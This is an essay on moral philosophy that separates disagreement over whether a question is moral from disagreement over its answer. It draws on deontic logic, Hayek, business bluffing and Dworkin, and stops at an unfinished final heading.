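# Disagreement over whether a question is moral, and disagreement over its answer

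## Two kinds of moral disagreement

Moral disagreement is conflict over questions of right and wrong, such as those raised by capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat. In a verdict disagreement, the usual kind, both sides accept that the question is moral but differ over the answer. In a scope disagreement, they differ over whether the question is moral at all. One side sees a possible wrong, while the other sees a matter of taste, law, prudence or private life and thinks moral argument is out of place. The two kinds are easy to confuse because they can arise over the same act and be expressed in nearly the same words.

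The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) illustrates its subject with Jane, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who thinks it is permitted. We can add two more people to this example. Tom says that what people eat is a matter of taste, like the choice between tea and coffee, and not a moral question. Nora has eaten meat all her life and has never considered whether doing so raises a moral question.

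Jane and Eric have a verdict disagreement, while Tom rejects the question they are both answering. Tom's disagreement with Eric is easier to miss than his disagreement with Jane, because both men will order the steak. Eric thinks that eating meat is open to moral examination and that it is morally acceptable. If Jane produced new evidence about how pigs suffer, Eric would have to consider whether his verdict still stood, whereas Tom could treat the evidence as irrelevant for as long as he kept his view. Tom's view is common in the United States, where 54% of adults called eating meat "not a moral issue" in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey (Evans and Corichi 2026, *Appendix*).

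Nora holds no position, and she might side with any of the others once someone puts the question to her. Tom has no verdict either, but he has considered the question and has a reason for rejecting it. An observer could not tell Nora apart from Tom or Eric by what they eat.

Standard accounts of moral disagreement fit Jane and Eric well but fit Tom awkwardly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists of every school can accept that people disagree morally when they have opposing moral convictions, but they differ over what makes those convictions opposed. Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, would say that Jane and Eric hold inconsistent beliefs about a single claim, just as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. Non-cognitivists who deny that moral convictions are beliefs see a clash of attitudes, such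 as desires that cannot both be satisfied. According to the crudest form of relativism, each speaker merely reports their own attitude, so both can be right. Critics object that this treats a clear case of disagreement as merely apparent.

Tom has no moral conviction about eating meat for anyone to oppose. On the realist account, he still contradicts Jane, because her claim can be true only if eating meat is open to moral assessment, and he believes it is not. The desire account makes Tom harder to distinguish from Eric, because Jane wants people to stop eating meat, and Tom's wish to carry on conflicts with hers just as Eric's does. Anyone who favours that account must add something, perhaps an attitude towards moral criticism itself, to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

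### What the question presupposes

Tom gives Jane's question what logicians call a corrective answer, one that denies something the question presupposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives the example "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" "There was" and "there was not" are direct answers, because either would settle what the speaker wanted to know. The question presupposes that the meeting took place, so "The meeting did not take place" is a corrective answer. *Questions* follows the logicians Belnap and Steel in defining a question's presuppositions as exactly those statements that logically must be true if any answer to the question is to be true. Most theorists do not count corrective answers as direct ones.

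The difference matters in conversation because anyone who answers a question directly accepts its presupposition. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands*, a teaching text, uses the example "Why did Zeke cheat on his Logic exam?" Someone who replies that Zeke had not studied grants that he cheated. A friend who believes Zeke is innocent has to reject the question rather than answer it. Tom is in the same position as the friend. If he says "it's fine" to keep the peace at dinner, the others will think he agrees with Eric.

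The question "Is this right or wrong?", read as a choice between two alternatives, presupposes that the act is one or the other, just as "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" can presuppose that he lives in one of those countries. This presupposition can fail in several ways. There may be no agent, as when a landslide buries a village. There may be an agent and an act but no moral standard that applies to the act, which is what Tom believes about eating meat. Or moral standards may apply but not settle whether the act is right or wrong. A scope disagreement is about whether the act is open to moral assessment at all, which Tom denies.

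Tom's position is easier to criticize when the question is put in Jane's own words, "Is it wrong to eat meat?" "No" is a direct answer to that question, and a critic may say that anyone who calls eating meat a matter of taste has given that answer.

### Required, forbidden, optional

"Right" is a loose word in any case. People use it both for what one must do and for what one may do. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, keeps these apart. The traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) has three verdicts, obligatory, impermissible and optional, or in plainer words required, forbidden and optional. A single notion is enough to define them all. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". Then:

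- p is required if O(p);
- p is forbidden if O(not-p);
- p is optional if neither O(p) nor O(not-p).

An act is permitted when it is not forbidden, so "permitted" covers both required and optional acts and is not a further verdict. Jane's verdict is that eating meat is forbidden. Eric's is presumably that it is optional, since hardly anyone thinks people have a duty to eat meat.

The definitions are enough to guarantee that every act gets at least one of the verdicts. To guarantee that it gets only one, the scheme also needs the assumption that obligations never conflict, meaning that O(p) and O(not-p) are never both true. Deontic logicians disagree about whether to accept this assumption.

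An optional act can still matter morally, though writers on the subject have regularly treated "optional" and "morally indifferent" as the same. Giving a kidney to a stranger, for example, is optional on most views but also admirable. A person who calls an act optional may therefore have thought hard about its moral features, whereas Tom claims that eating meat has none. The traditional scheme has no separate category for his claim, because it defines "optional" as neither required nor forbidden.

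### The two opposites of "moral"

Ordinary English adds to the confusion by using "moral" in two senses. The philosopher William Frankena (1973), in *Ethics*, points out that the word often means "right" or "good", and its opposite is then "immoral". In phrases such as "moral problem", "moral code" and "moral argument", it means "pertaining to morality", and its opposite is "nonmoral". Lee (2004) illustrates both senses with two acts. Helping an elderly person across the street is moral, while knifing her and taking her money is immoral, but both acts belong to the sphere of the moral as opposed to the non-moral.

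Not every question about what people ought to do is a moral question, and not every non-moral question is a question of fact. Frankena gives examples of non-moral judgements about what to do. In building a bookcase, one should use nails and not Scotch tape. In American football, on fourth down with thirteen yards to go, the right thing to do is to punt. A person who ignores these judgements gets something wrong, but a builder who relies on tape has made a bad bookcase, not committed a moral offence. Prudence, law and etiquette also have their own "should". Frankena separates morality from prudence, which concerns the agent's own desires and interests. Law differs from morality in that legislatures and courts can change it deliberately and back it with physical force, and etiquette differs in that it rests largely on appearance, taste and convenience.

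When Tom says that eating meat is not a moral matter, he means that it is non-moral, not that it is immoral. A subtler mistake is to treat "this is a moral judgement" as if it meant "this judgement is correct". Psychologists have studied how children distinguish moral rules from conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* observes that some authors in this field offer evidence that a judgement is moral rather than conventional, and then write as though they had shown it to be true. But such evidence does not establish the judgement's truth. Jane's judgement about meat is a moral one whether or not it is true, and so is a fanatic's judgement that cruelty is a duty.

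In *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?*, Midgley compares the word "moral" to a carpet too small for its room, which people keep moving to cover whatever floor is bare. She would rather find where it is most needed than throw it out. The sense that matters here is the one opposed to "non-moral".

### Four positions that resemble Tom's

People who shrug off a moral question, or say it is not really a question, need not agree with Tom, since some of them think the answer is too obvious to discuss. Evans and Corichi (2026), in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, asked about 15 behaviours that are at least partly in dispute. They left out murder and stealing, which nearly everyone would call wrong, and asking for directions and picking up litter, which presumably everyone would find acceptable. Someone who laughs at the question "Is murder wrong?" still has a firm verdict and would think a dissenter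 morally mistaken. Dismissals are harder to interpret when the behaviour is innocent. Someone who dismisses the question of whether one may ask for directions might think it is obviously permitted, or might think morality has nothing to do with it, and has probably never had a reason to decide which.

Not knowing the answer differs from both Tom's position and Nora's. *On questions in standard pragma-dialectics*, a discussion of one theory of argumentation, quotes an example in which three people hear someone claim on television that women have a logic of their own. One agrees, one disagrees, and one does not know, but all three are considering the same question. A listener who objected that logic does not come in male and female varieties would be doing what Tom does. In *Moral uncertainty*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a diner has to choose between foie gras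 and a vegetarian risotto, and she thinks there is a 55% chance that animal welfare has no moral significance. She accepts that there is something to be right or wrong about, and she puts odds on it. She might also be unsure whether Tom is right that such a question is not a moral one, and an honest "I don't know" would not show which doubt she has. Nora has neither doubt, because she has not yet reached a question she could be unsure about.

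The position closest to Tom's is that the question has no determinate answer. Someone might think this about the morality of eating meat, perhaps because she sees no common scale on which to compare a diner's pleasure with an animal's suffering. For her, the question is like asking whether a man who has lost about half his hair is bald. It may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that he is, but a man can be bald. For Tom, it is like asking whether the number seven is bald, which is not even a borderline case. Both will deny that "right or wrong?" has a true direct answer here, so asking them for a verdict will not tell them apart. Asking whether any moral consideration bears on eating meat will, because she can name the pleasure and the suffering, while Tom will say that there are none.

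Another guest says, "I know, but it's Christmas." He accepts that there is a moral reason not to eat the turkey but thinks something else overrides it. If that other consideration is also moral, he faces a conflict between moral principles, which is how Frankena says most moral problems arise. Frankena's example is Socrates, who believed that a god had given him a duty to teach and that this duty took precedence over his duty to obey the state. Someone who weighs moral considerations in this way has already accepted that the question is a moral one.

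It is harder to say what has happened when mere pleasure outweighs a moral reason. In a note to *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) describes someone who believes that there is no moral reason against eating meat and a prudential reason in favour of it, so that eating meat is the best choice all things considered. (This description fits both Eric and Tom, so the phrase "no moral reason against" does not distinguish them.) The Christmas guest does see a moral reason against eating meat, but gives more weight to his appetite. Some philosophers would say that he has misdescribed himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a proposal that a principle counts as a moral principle for a person only if she regards it as overriding or supremely important. On that view, a guest who sincerely ranks Christmas dinner above the principle does not hold it as a moral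 principle, and his position is closer to Tom's than it sounds. But the proposal never came close to general acceptance, and without it there is nothing puzzling about someone giving a moral reason less weight than pleasure.

None of this yet shows that Tom has a stable position. If whatever morality does not forbid is thereby permitted, he may have said the same thing as Eric in other words, and every scope disagreement would turn out to be a verdict disagreement. One problem, then, is whether the two kinds of disagreement are really distinct. The other concerns Nora, who has made no mistake in reasoning about meat because she has not reasoned about it. She and Jane are not arguing about it either, so no argument between them will reveal the omission. If Jane is right, Nora does wrong at most meals without holding a single false belief about whether it is wrong. If Eric is right, she does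 nothing wrong, but only by luck. If Tom is right, it is not obvious that she has missed anything. What a person loses by never considering whether something is wrong therefore depends partly on whether that is a moral question.

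## Reasons given for denying that a moral question arises

Tom rejected Jane's question on the ground that food is a matter of taste. Other people who reject a moral question say that the act affects nobody who counts, that nobody chose the outcome, that the decision is the agent's own business, or that a whole practice, such as business or war, runs on rules of its own. (Error theorists, who think that no judgement ascribing a moral property is true, object to morality as a whole and not to its application to meat.)

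Each of the five reasons combines a claim about the case with a claim about what morality covers. A gardener who pours boiling water on an ants' nest and says "they're only ants" believes something about ants, perhaps that they feel nothing, and assumes that such creatures have no moral standing. An opponent can dispute either claim on factual, conceptual or moral grounds. Whether ants feel pain is a factual question that evidence can settle, what the word "moral" means is a conceptual question, and whether a creature's pain should matter to us is a moral question. If only a moral argument could defeat a reason, that reason rests on a moral premise.

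### "It affects nobody who counts"

If biologists showed that ants feel pain, the gardener would have to give up his claim about the case. He could still reply that the pain of something so small does not matter, but then he would be defending a moral view. Even if ants feel nothing, an opponent may argue that living things deserve some consideration whether or not they feel, and no experiment on ants would settle that question.

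Facts settle even less in disputes about embryos. A researcher who discards a five-day-old embryo and a critic who objects can agree about its cells, its lack of a nervous system and what it might have become in a womb, and still disagree about whether it has moral standing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, the philosopher Bernard Gert thought that people disagree fundamentally about who morality protects, and that such disputes have no unique right answer. If he was right, more embryology will not resolve the disagreement between the researcher and the critic.

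Whole societies have used this reason against other people. The encyclopedia describes moralities that put group loyalty above preventing harm, so that a loyal act may not count as immoral even if it badly harms innocent outsiders. People with such a code can accept that outsiders feel pain, so anyone who thinks they are wrong to leave outsiders out is making a moral criticism rather than correcting a mistake about biology.

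### "Nobody chose it"

When a tree falls on a walker and kills him, nobody accuses the tree of doing wrong, because a tree does not act. This reason assumes that morality assesses only what agents do or fail to do. Few people dispute that assumption, which is close to being a point about the concept of morality. But a fact can defeat the reason. If the council had a report that the trunk was rotten and left the tree standing for another winter, there is a moral question about the council.

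Econlib, a website on economics, compares the falling tree to a much more contentious case, the pattern of incomes in a market economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek held that this pattern is neither just nor unjust, because justice is a standard for human conduct and nobody chose the pattern. Hayek (1979), in *Social Justice, Socialism & Democracy*, wrote, "There can be no distributive justice where no one distributes." Each buyer and seller may behave as justly as possible, he argues, but what each ends up with depends on circumstances across the whole society that no one person knows, so nobody intended or could have foreseen the result.

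Hayek's argument has a conceptual premise, that only conduct can be just, and a factual one, that nobody intends or foresees the result. Lister (2011), in *The 'Mirage' of Social Justice*, thinks the conceptual premise does not fully support Hayek's conclusion. In his longer discussion, Hayek first allows that a state of affairs can be unjust if we hold someone responsible for causing or allowing it. He then claims that only situations created by human will can be just or unjust, which does not follow. If someone had a duty to relieve a person's poverty and did nothing, the poverty would be unjust even though nobody had intended it. Lister adds that Hayek never denies that we may have a duty to relieve suffering, including suffering from natural causes.

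The factual premise can also be disputed. *Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2023) points out that a thorough critique of social justice must address the claim that the rules of the game predictably favour some groups over others. A legislature that weakens tenants' rights cannot foresee which families will have to move, but may well foresee that most of them will be poor. How much it could foresee is a factual question, but whether it owed those families anything is a moral one. The appeal to an unchosen outcome is therefore purely factual only where nobody could have prevented or corrected the outcome.

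Hayek does not keep to his denial. Later in the same lecture, he says that we must accept the results of the market as fair so long as everyone obeys the same rules and no one cheats, and that incredibly high incomes may sometimes be just. Here he is answering the moral question, as Eric does, after first denying that it arises, as Tom does. Perhaps he means only that people got their incomes under just rules, but then incomes can also be unjust when the rules are unjust.

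### "That's a matter of manners, or taste, or technique"

The fact that etiquette or law governs an act does not by itself rule out a moral question about it. Someone who says that picking one's teeth at the table is bad manners but not a moral matter assumes that morality has nothing to add where etiquette applies. But law and morality often govern the same conduct, and people criticize and change laws on moral grounds. An employer who calls a dismissal "a legal matter" would also have to show that nothing else is at stake to establish that the law is the only standard that applies.

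Whether more than technique or prudence is at stake is often a question of fact. Frankena's advice to build a bookcase with nails rather than tape is only about carpentry if the worst that can happen is that the books fall on the floor. If the builder knows that the shelf will hang over a child's bed, his choice also raises a moral question, though the carpentry has not changed. Similarly, a single woman who puts her savings into one risky share may only be imprudent, but if the money was for her family's rent, she is also open to moral criticism.

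Part of the dispute over manners may be about words. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes used "small morals" for such things as how a man should "pick his teeth before company", and distinguished them from the qualities that let people live together in peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that writers who count etiquette as part of morality almost always use "morality" to mean the code that a particular society puts forward, not one that all rational people would accept. Two diners could therefore agree about everything a guest did and how much it matters, and still disagree about whether to call it moral. They could settle that disagreement by explaining how they were using the word.

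Appeals to taste are harder to assess. Tea or coffee is a matter of taste because nothing is at stake except the drinker's enjoyment. Eating meat is a matter of taste only if what happens to the pig does not count. Tom's reason therefore depends on the same kind of premise as the gardener's, and Jane can attack it in the same way.

### "It's my own business"

A man who lives alone drinks himself to sleep every night. When his sister objects, he tells her that it is his own business. He may mean that she has no right to interfere, whether or not he is doing wrong. If so, he is not denying that a moral question arises. Many people think that adultery is wrong and also that the neighbours should keep out of it, and "you should keep out of it" is itself a moral claim about how other people ought to behave.

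He may instead mean that morality does not cover what a person does to himself. That applies to his drinking only if it affects nobody else, which his sister can dispute with facts. Perhaps he drives to work before he is sober, or their mother relies on him in the night. He also has to assume that morality governs only how people treat one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people treat this as part of the definition of morality, and others as a substantive claim of moral theory. If it is a definition, his sister misuses a word when she tells him that he is wronging himself. If it is theory, she holds a different one, on which people owe something to themselves, and he needs a moral argument against her. Even the definition would help him little, because she could give up the word "moral" and ask whether he has a serious reason to stop.

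Psychological studies have found that some people see abortion as a matter that involves nobody but the pregnant woman. That view depends on whether the fetus has moral standing. A speaker might avoid that question by holding that a woman's authority over her own body would prevail even if the fetus had moral standing, but that is a moral claim about whose interests come first.

### "Business is business"

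Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, describes a man selling a house who tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will accept, when he would take $80,000. By standard definitions, this is a lie. Albert Carr's much-discussed 1968 essay defended such tactics by comparing business to poker. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, sets out an argument he thinks resembles Carr's. In this argument, negotiation is like a game with its own rules, one of which allows players to lie. Anyone who plays consents to the rules, so lying in negotiation is morally acceptable.

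"Morally acceptable" is a moral judgment, and the argument for it depends on the moral premise that people who have consented to a tactic cannot complain of it. On this version, the comparison with poker gives a moral reason for thinking that the seller does no wrong, so it does not place business outside morality.

*Of Dice and Men* points out that Carr's comparison conflates games in general with poker in particular. Only some games involve bluffing, so showing that business is a game would not show that its rules allow bluffing.

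Other critics have attacked the step about consent. Charles Sherwood argued in 2021 that real tacit consent can always be made explicit without spoiling the transaction. A diner who orders from a menu tacitly agrees to pay, and if the restaurateur made him sign a promise to do so, the meal could still go ahead. But if negotiators openly agreed to lie to each other, Sherwood thought, their talk would lose nearly all its content. Strudler answers with the parlour game Liar, Liar, whose players score points by deceiving one another about their own lives. Everyone who joins consents to being lied to, and the game still works because nobody knows which statements are lies.

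Consent to lying is therefore possible, but Strudler doubts that negotiators give it. Someone who accepts a lift from a friend who sometimes drives drunk has not consented to his being drunk this time. Similarly, a person can agree to haggle with a car dealer without agreeing to the dealer's lies. Strudler instead defends bluffing about one's lowest price by appealing to what he calls assumption of risk. A person who knowingly and voluntarily takes a risk has no complaint when it comes about, provided it was fair to impose the risk on her. Fairness is a moral condition, so this defence does not exempt business from morality either.

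Gauthier (1982), in *No Need for Morality*, argues for exempting perfectly competitive markets from morality without relying on consent. He treats morality as an impartial constraint on self-interest, which people need only when pursuing their own gain leaves them worse off than they could all have been. In a perfectly competitive market, this never happens. The market reaches an equilibrium, in which each person's behaviour is the best response to everyone else's. Economists can prove that this equilibrium is also an optimum, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Since people don't need morality in such a market, Gauthier concludes that market outcomes are "neither right nor wrong".

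Gauthier's argument makes several assumptions about the market, and he says which are factual. One factual assumption is that if one person eats a loaf, nobody else can. He treats private ownership of what people bring to market as a normative assumption, and he grants that market arrangements are fair only if they start from fair conditions. His exemption covers the operation of the market and leaves open who should have owned what at the start. It does not help the house seller either, because it applies to perfect competition, where no individual can influence prices and so there is nothing to bluff about. When one seller faces one buyer, many different prices would suit them both, which is why such bargaining involves so much posturing, as Heath (2007) explains in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*.

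Heath also objects that no real market meets the conditions of perfect competition, since there are always side effects on third parties and people who know more than those they trade with. In Hungary in 1994, competing paprika makers ground old paint, much of it lead-based, into the spice to improve its colour, and caused an epidemic of lead poisoning. Heath argues that competition licenses some conduct that everyday morality would discourage, because competition benefits people outside the contest. Drivers gain when petrol stations undercut each other, and nobody wants the owners to ask how they would like being undercut themselves. But competitive institutions "do not dissolve morality". They grant highly specific exemptions, and someone who claims one has to show that the tactic serves the point of the competition. The fact that people expect a tactic is not enough to excuse it. Heath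 borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum, in which a used-car buyer fully expects the dealer to deceive him about the car's defects, but this does not entitle the dealer to do so.

People who say that all is fair in war make a similar claim, but few of them mean it without limit. Someone who excuses killing enemy soldiers in battle but not killing prisoners believes in a specific exemption, and needs a moral reason for treating the two differently.

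### Changing the fact

Verdict disagreements often stem from disagreements about facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may differ over the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects. Scope disagreements can also stem from disagreements about facts. One way to test for this is to ask whether the speaker would accept the question as moral if the fact they cite were different and everything else stayed the same. A speaker who says yes already holds a conditional moral view, that right and wrong would apply if the facts were different.

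Suppose that scalded ants suffered as much as scalded dogs. If the gardener says that he would then have to ask whether it was right to use the boiling water, he and his critic agree about what matters, and evidence about insect nervous systems would help them more than an argument about ethics. If he says that ants would still be only ants, they have a moral disagreement about the standing of ants, which research on insects cannot settle.

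The test also gives a clear result for market incomes. Suppose an official had allotted each person exactly the income the market now gives them. Hayek would accept that this raised a question of justice. In a passage Lister quotes, he writes that distributive justice has meaning only within an organization. He also admitted that in many instances the market's allocation would be very unjust if someone had made it deliberately. He therefore already holds a conditional moral verdict on market incomes. People can still dispute whether the legislators who write the rules of the market are enough like that official, which depends partly on how much they can foresee and partly on what they owe to the people affected.

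The test gives a less clear result for bluffing. A speaker who says bluffing is only part of the game might be assuming that the other side bluffs too. Carson thinks misstating one's position is usually permissible if one has good reason to think the other party is doing the same, and usually not otherwise. If the speaker would object to bluffing a candid first-time buyer, the speaker holds a conditional moral view by this test. But the speaker might instead cite the players' consent. Strudler imagines Puritanical Paolo, who joins a poker game after announcing that lying is wrong and that he does not consent to it. The other players laugh and deal him in. Most people would probably agree with Strudler that the others may still bluff Paolo, even though he has not consented.

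A speaker who agrees with them has answered no to the test, which could mean several things. He may believe that morality has no place at a poker table, or that it does but bluffing Paolo is permitted because Paolo knew the risk. Or consent may never have been his real reason. We can suppose instead that Paolo did not know the rules, or that somebody forced him to play. If the speaker then objects, we have found what he was relying on. If he does not, he might still object because of some other fact we have not thought of, so a run of negative answers never quite proves that he holds no moral view about poker.

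The test also doesn't help when the "fact" that the speaker cites is really a moral claim. The researcher might say that an embryo is not the kind of being that has rights. If we ask her to suppose that it is, we are asking her to suppose that her moral premise is false. We already know that she would then accept the question as moral.

### The opposite complaint

Tom may complain that the mistake is Jane's, because she has turned a harmless preference into a moral issue, as people sometimes do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man brought up to believe that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. It would be odd to tell him that his judgement is not a moral one, since he may feel guilty when he wears shorts and think that other men should too. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues from examples like this that the content of a judgement cannot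 show whether it is moral, because many people morally condemn acts that he regards as harmless, such as burning a flag.

The critic of the man who hates shorts should therefore say that the man has made an unsupported moral judgement. To defend this, the critic will have to use one of the reasons already discussed, probably that shorts hurt nobody or that clothes are a matter of taste. These are good reasons in the case of shorts, but they are less secure against someone who condemns flag-burning, because some moral codes treat loyalty or sanctity as more important than avoiding harm. Someone who argues that an act isn't a moral matter because it is harmless assumes that those codes are wrong, which is also a moral premise.

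The test also works in this direction. We can ask the man whether shorts would still be wrong if nobody minded them. If he says no, his objection was about giving offence, and he and his critic can discuss how much offence shorts give. If he says yes, he needs to give the critic another reason. Jane is in a stronger position because she can point to the suffering of pigs, and Tom has to say either that the suffering is not real or that it does not count.

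Hayek makes the same complaint on a much larger scale. He regards "social justice" as a phrase people use to assert that a claim is justified without giving a reason. He traces its appeal to the hunting bands of fifty or so in which human beings lived for most of their history, whose members shared out the prey according to each one's importance to the group. Hayek thinks we have inherited feelings that suited such bands and now direct them at a market, where nobody is sharing anything out. He may be right about the origin of the feelings, though he offers little evidence for it in the lecture. But a feeling that began in a hunting band could still be a response to something that matters, so its history does not settle whether a rich society owes anything to its poorest members.

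## Whether "not a moral matter" means "permitted"

Tom says that morality has nothing to do with eating meat. But if every act that morality does not forbid is permitted, he agrees with Eric that eating meat is permitted, whether he means to or not. *Objectivity and Truth*, by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1996), makes an argument that points this way. It mainly targets philosophers who deny that any moral judgement is objectively true, but it also bears on people like Tom, who say that morality does not apply to one area of life.

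### Four people argue about an abortion

Dworkin imagines four people, here called Ruth, Paul, Clara and Max, arguing about abortion in a case where doctors have diagnosed a serious abnormality in the fetus. Ruth holds that abortion is forbidden in this case, and Paul holds that it is mandatory. Clara thinks it is permitted but not mandatory. Max thinks all three are mistaken, because no moral judgement can be true or false.

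Clara sides with neither Ruth nor Paul, but she is not neutral, since she thinks they are both wrong. According to Dworkin, her view also implies that it would be wrong to interfere with the decision on moral grounds, whichever way it goes. Max must think it a mistake either to demand or to oppose an abortion on moral grounds. Dworkin concludes that Max's view has the same implications for action as Clara's and is no more neutral than hers.

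Max and Clara still believe different things. Dworkin grants that calling a statement neither true nor false is different from calling it false, but he denies that this difference keeps Max out of the argument. If Max wants to leave other people's moral views intact, he has to show that he is rejecting something other than those views.

### Scepticism from inside morality and from outside it

An internal sceptic, in Dworkin's terms, rejects some moral claims because he accepts another. For example, many people deny that sexual acts are right or wrong in themselves because they believe that only suffering is bad in itself. The moral claim he accepts may also be about what would be true if things were different. Someone who says that morality is empty because there is no God assumes that only a God's will could have created obligations.

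Dworkin's example closest to Tom is people who say it makes no sense to call a nation's trade policy morally right or wrong. He thinks they usually assume that officials should act only in the interests of their own citizens. Suppose a minister puts a tariff on imported shirts and a factory abroad has to close. When a reporter asks whether this was fair to the workers, the minister replies that trade is not a moral matter, because his job is to look after people at home. The reason he gives is a duty, and he would presumably condemn a successor who ruined shirtmakers at home as a favour to a foreign friend, so he does believe that a trade policy can be wrong. He is making a moral judgment that harm to foreigners does not make it wrong.

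An external sceptic claims to judge morality as a whole without relying on any moral belief. Dworkin calls this austerity. Most also claim neutrality, meaning they take no side in moral disputes. They agree that genocide is wrong and deny only that its wrongness is an objective fact. The philosopher J. L. Mackie claimed austerity but not neutrality. He thought philosophical arguments with no moral premises showed that ordinary morality is false.

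Dworkin argues against neutrality by asking what it means to add that something is "objectively" wrong. If Ruth says that abortion is wrong and then that it is objectively wrong, she most naturally means that it would be wrong even if nobody thought so. A sceptic who denies this must say there is no moral objection to abortion in a society that approves of it. Ruth would dispute that as fiercely as she disputes Clara's view, and for the same reasons.

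He argues against austerity that no discovery about the world can overturn a moral belief unless it is combined with another moral belief. He imagines a rich man who thinks that justice requires higher taxes on people like him. Scientists then prove that everyone always acts from self-interest, often unconsciously. The man must accept that a hidden selfish motive led him to his opinion, but he never thought the taxes were just because he was unselfish. The discovery may destroy his morality if he believes, with Kant, that only acts done from reason rather than self-interest have moral worth, but it need not change his mind about the taxes if he believes that acts are right when they increase happiness.

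### Why Tom does not win by default

Tom may say that he has no theory about this. He sees nothing moral about a steak, and he thinks Jane should have to prove otherwise. Dworkin discusses a similar attitude in people who say that a hard moral question has no right answer. They often treat this as the modest position when no argument convinces them. Dworkin replies that such a person is entitled only to say that she is uncertain. To say that the question has no right answer, she needs a reason to think it has none.

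The difference has practical effects. Dworkin reports the Catholic Church's position that even people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because abortion would be so terrible if the fetus turned out to be one. That argument has some force for a person in doubt, but none for a person convinced that there is no right answer. Similarly, if Tom were only unsure whether eating meat raises a moral question, he would have reason to be careful about what he ate, and he could not dismiss Jane.

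Dworkin also has an example in which someone rejects a whole kind of assessment, as Tom does. Some wine lovers call Pétrus, a Bordeaux, nobler than any Beaujolais. Their critics think the idea of nobility doesn't apply to wine, though it may apply to music. Dworkin says the critics' view is itself aesthetic, because it depends on a sense of where an aesthetic idea applies. By the same reasoning, Tom's view that morality has no place at the dinner table is a moral view.

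This seems right about Tom, who has to assume that what happens to the pig does not count. It is less convincing as a general rule, because nobody seems to need a moral premise to deny that a landslide did wrong. Dworkin would probably disagree, since he counts the idea that morality assesses free choices as a theoretical moral judgement, and he notes that some cultures have rejected that idea. But if every claim about what morality applies to is moral just because of its subject, then Tom's claim is moral by classification. Jane would gain little from this, because she would still have to convince him that the pig's suffering matters.

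### What Max can say to a hospital manager

To test Dworkin's claim that Clara's view and Max's have the same implications for action, suppose a hospital manager cancels the abortion because the surgeon is expensive. Clara can say that he was wrong to interfere, but only if she believes that the decision belongs to the woman. Believing that the abortion is permitted isn't enough, because interfering with a permitted act can also be permitted, as when the rules of football let one side shoot and the other block the shot. Clara can consistently hold this further belief, and most people who share her view probably do. Max cannot say that the manager did wrong, because on his view that judgement is no truer than Ruth's.

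If the manager had cited the sanctity of life, Max and Clara could both have told him that his reason was a bad one. They agree that nobody has a good moral reason to stop the abortion, but only Clara can add that there is a moral reason not to stop it. Dworkin's wording makes this difference easy to miss. He writes that on Clara's view, interfering on moral grounds would be "wrong", whereas on Max's view, demanding or opposing an abortion on moral grounds is a "mistake", which need not wrong anyone.

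A later passage in the same essay supports this criticism. Dworkin considers a man who is sure there is no right answer to whether a fetus is a person. He might still want to ban abortion because it upsets people who think otherwise, or he might want to allow it because he thinks it unjust for the state to limit liberty by taking sides on a question with no answer. His view that there is no right answer is compatible with both policies, and he needs a further belief about injustice to conclude that abortion should be allowed.

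Dworkin can reply that Max is still not neutral. If Max persuaded Ruth, she would lose her reason for opposing the operation, so he has taken a side against her. The test doesn't refute this, but a person can take a side in a dispute without sharing the disputants' way of thinking. Tully (2014), in *Moral Error Theory*, compares moral language, as some sceptics see it, to talk about witches. Anyone in Salem who said there were no witches sided with the accused, since a court that believed him would have had to acquit, but he did so without offering a rival theory of witchcraft.

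Dworkin could resist the comparison by drawing on what he writes about astrology. Astrologers claim that the stars cause events on earth, and people who blame a witch for a dead cow also make a causal claim, so science can show that both are wrong. He holds that morality makes no causal claims for science to refute. Max therefore needs some other kind of argument, and the dispute is over whether there can be one that uses no moral premise.

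Otsuka (1996) tries to supply something close to it. He thinks Dworkin needs to answer a more modest sceptic than Max, one who agrees that torturing babies is wrong but denies that it would be wrong if nobody thought so. Otsuka imagines people who are just as certain that eating with one's fingers would be gauche even if nobody thought so. He suspects that many well-off Victorians thought this way. Their belief fitted their other beliefs about manners and did not conflict with science, yet it was unjustified. He suggests that our belief in objective moral truths may be no better founded. Societies that did not teach people to treat the ban on killing as objective may have died out, whereas no society needed to treat table manners as objective in order to survive.

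Dworkin answers that we are more certain that torture is wrong than we could be of any such theory. Otsuka replies that the theory is meant to explain away that certainty. He describes a man at a party who is suddenly overwhelmed by the thought that life is pointless. A friend guesses that somebody has put LSD in his drink. The man is far more certain that life is pointless than the friend is about the LSD, but if the friend is right, the man's certainty is no evidence that life is pointless. This is a good objection to relying on certainty, but it gives us a reason to trust our moral beliefs less, not a reason to think they are false, so it does not establish Max's conclusion.

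Smith (2006), in *Ronald Dworkin and the External Sceptic*, concedes that sceptical claims can be read as moral claims but denies that this is the only intelligible reading. His example is a relativist who holds that moral beliefs are true only relative to a perspective, and that people would not all reach the same perspective even if they corrected every error in their reasoning. This view sounds more like a prediction about reasoning than advice about how to live. Smith's conclusion seems safer, because Dworkin has shown that many familiar reasons for setting morality aside contain a moral premise, as the minister's did, but not that every possible reason must.

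### A code that is silent

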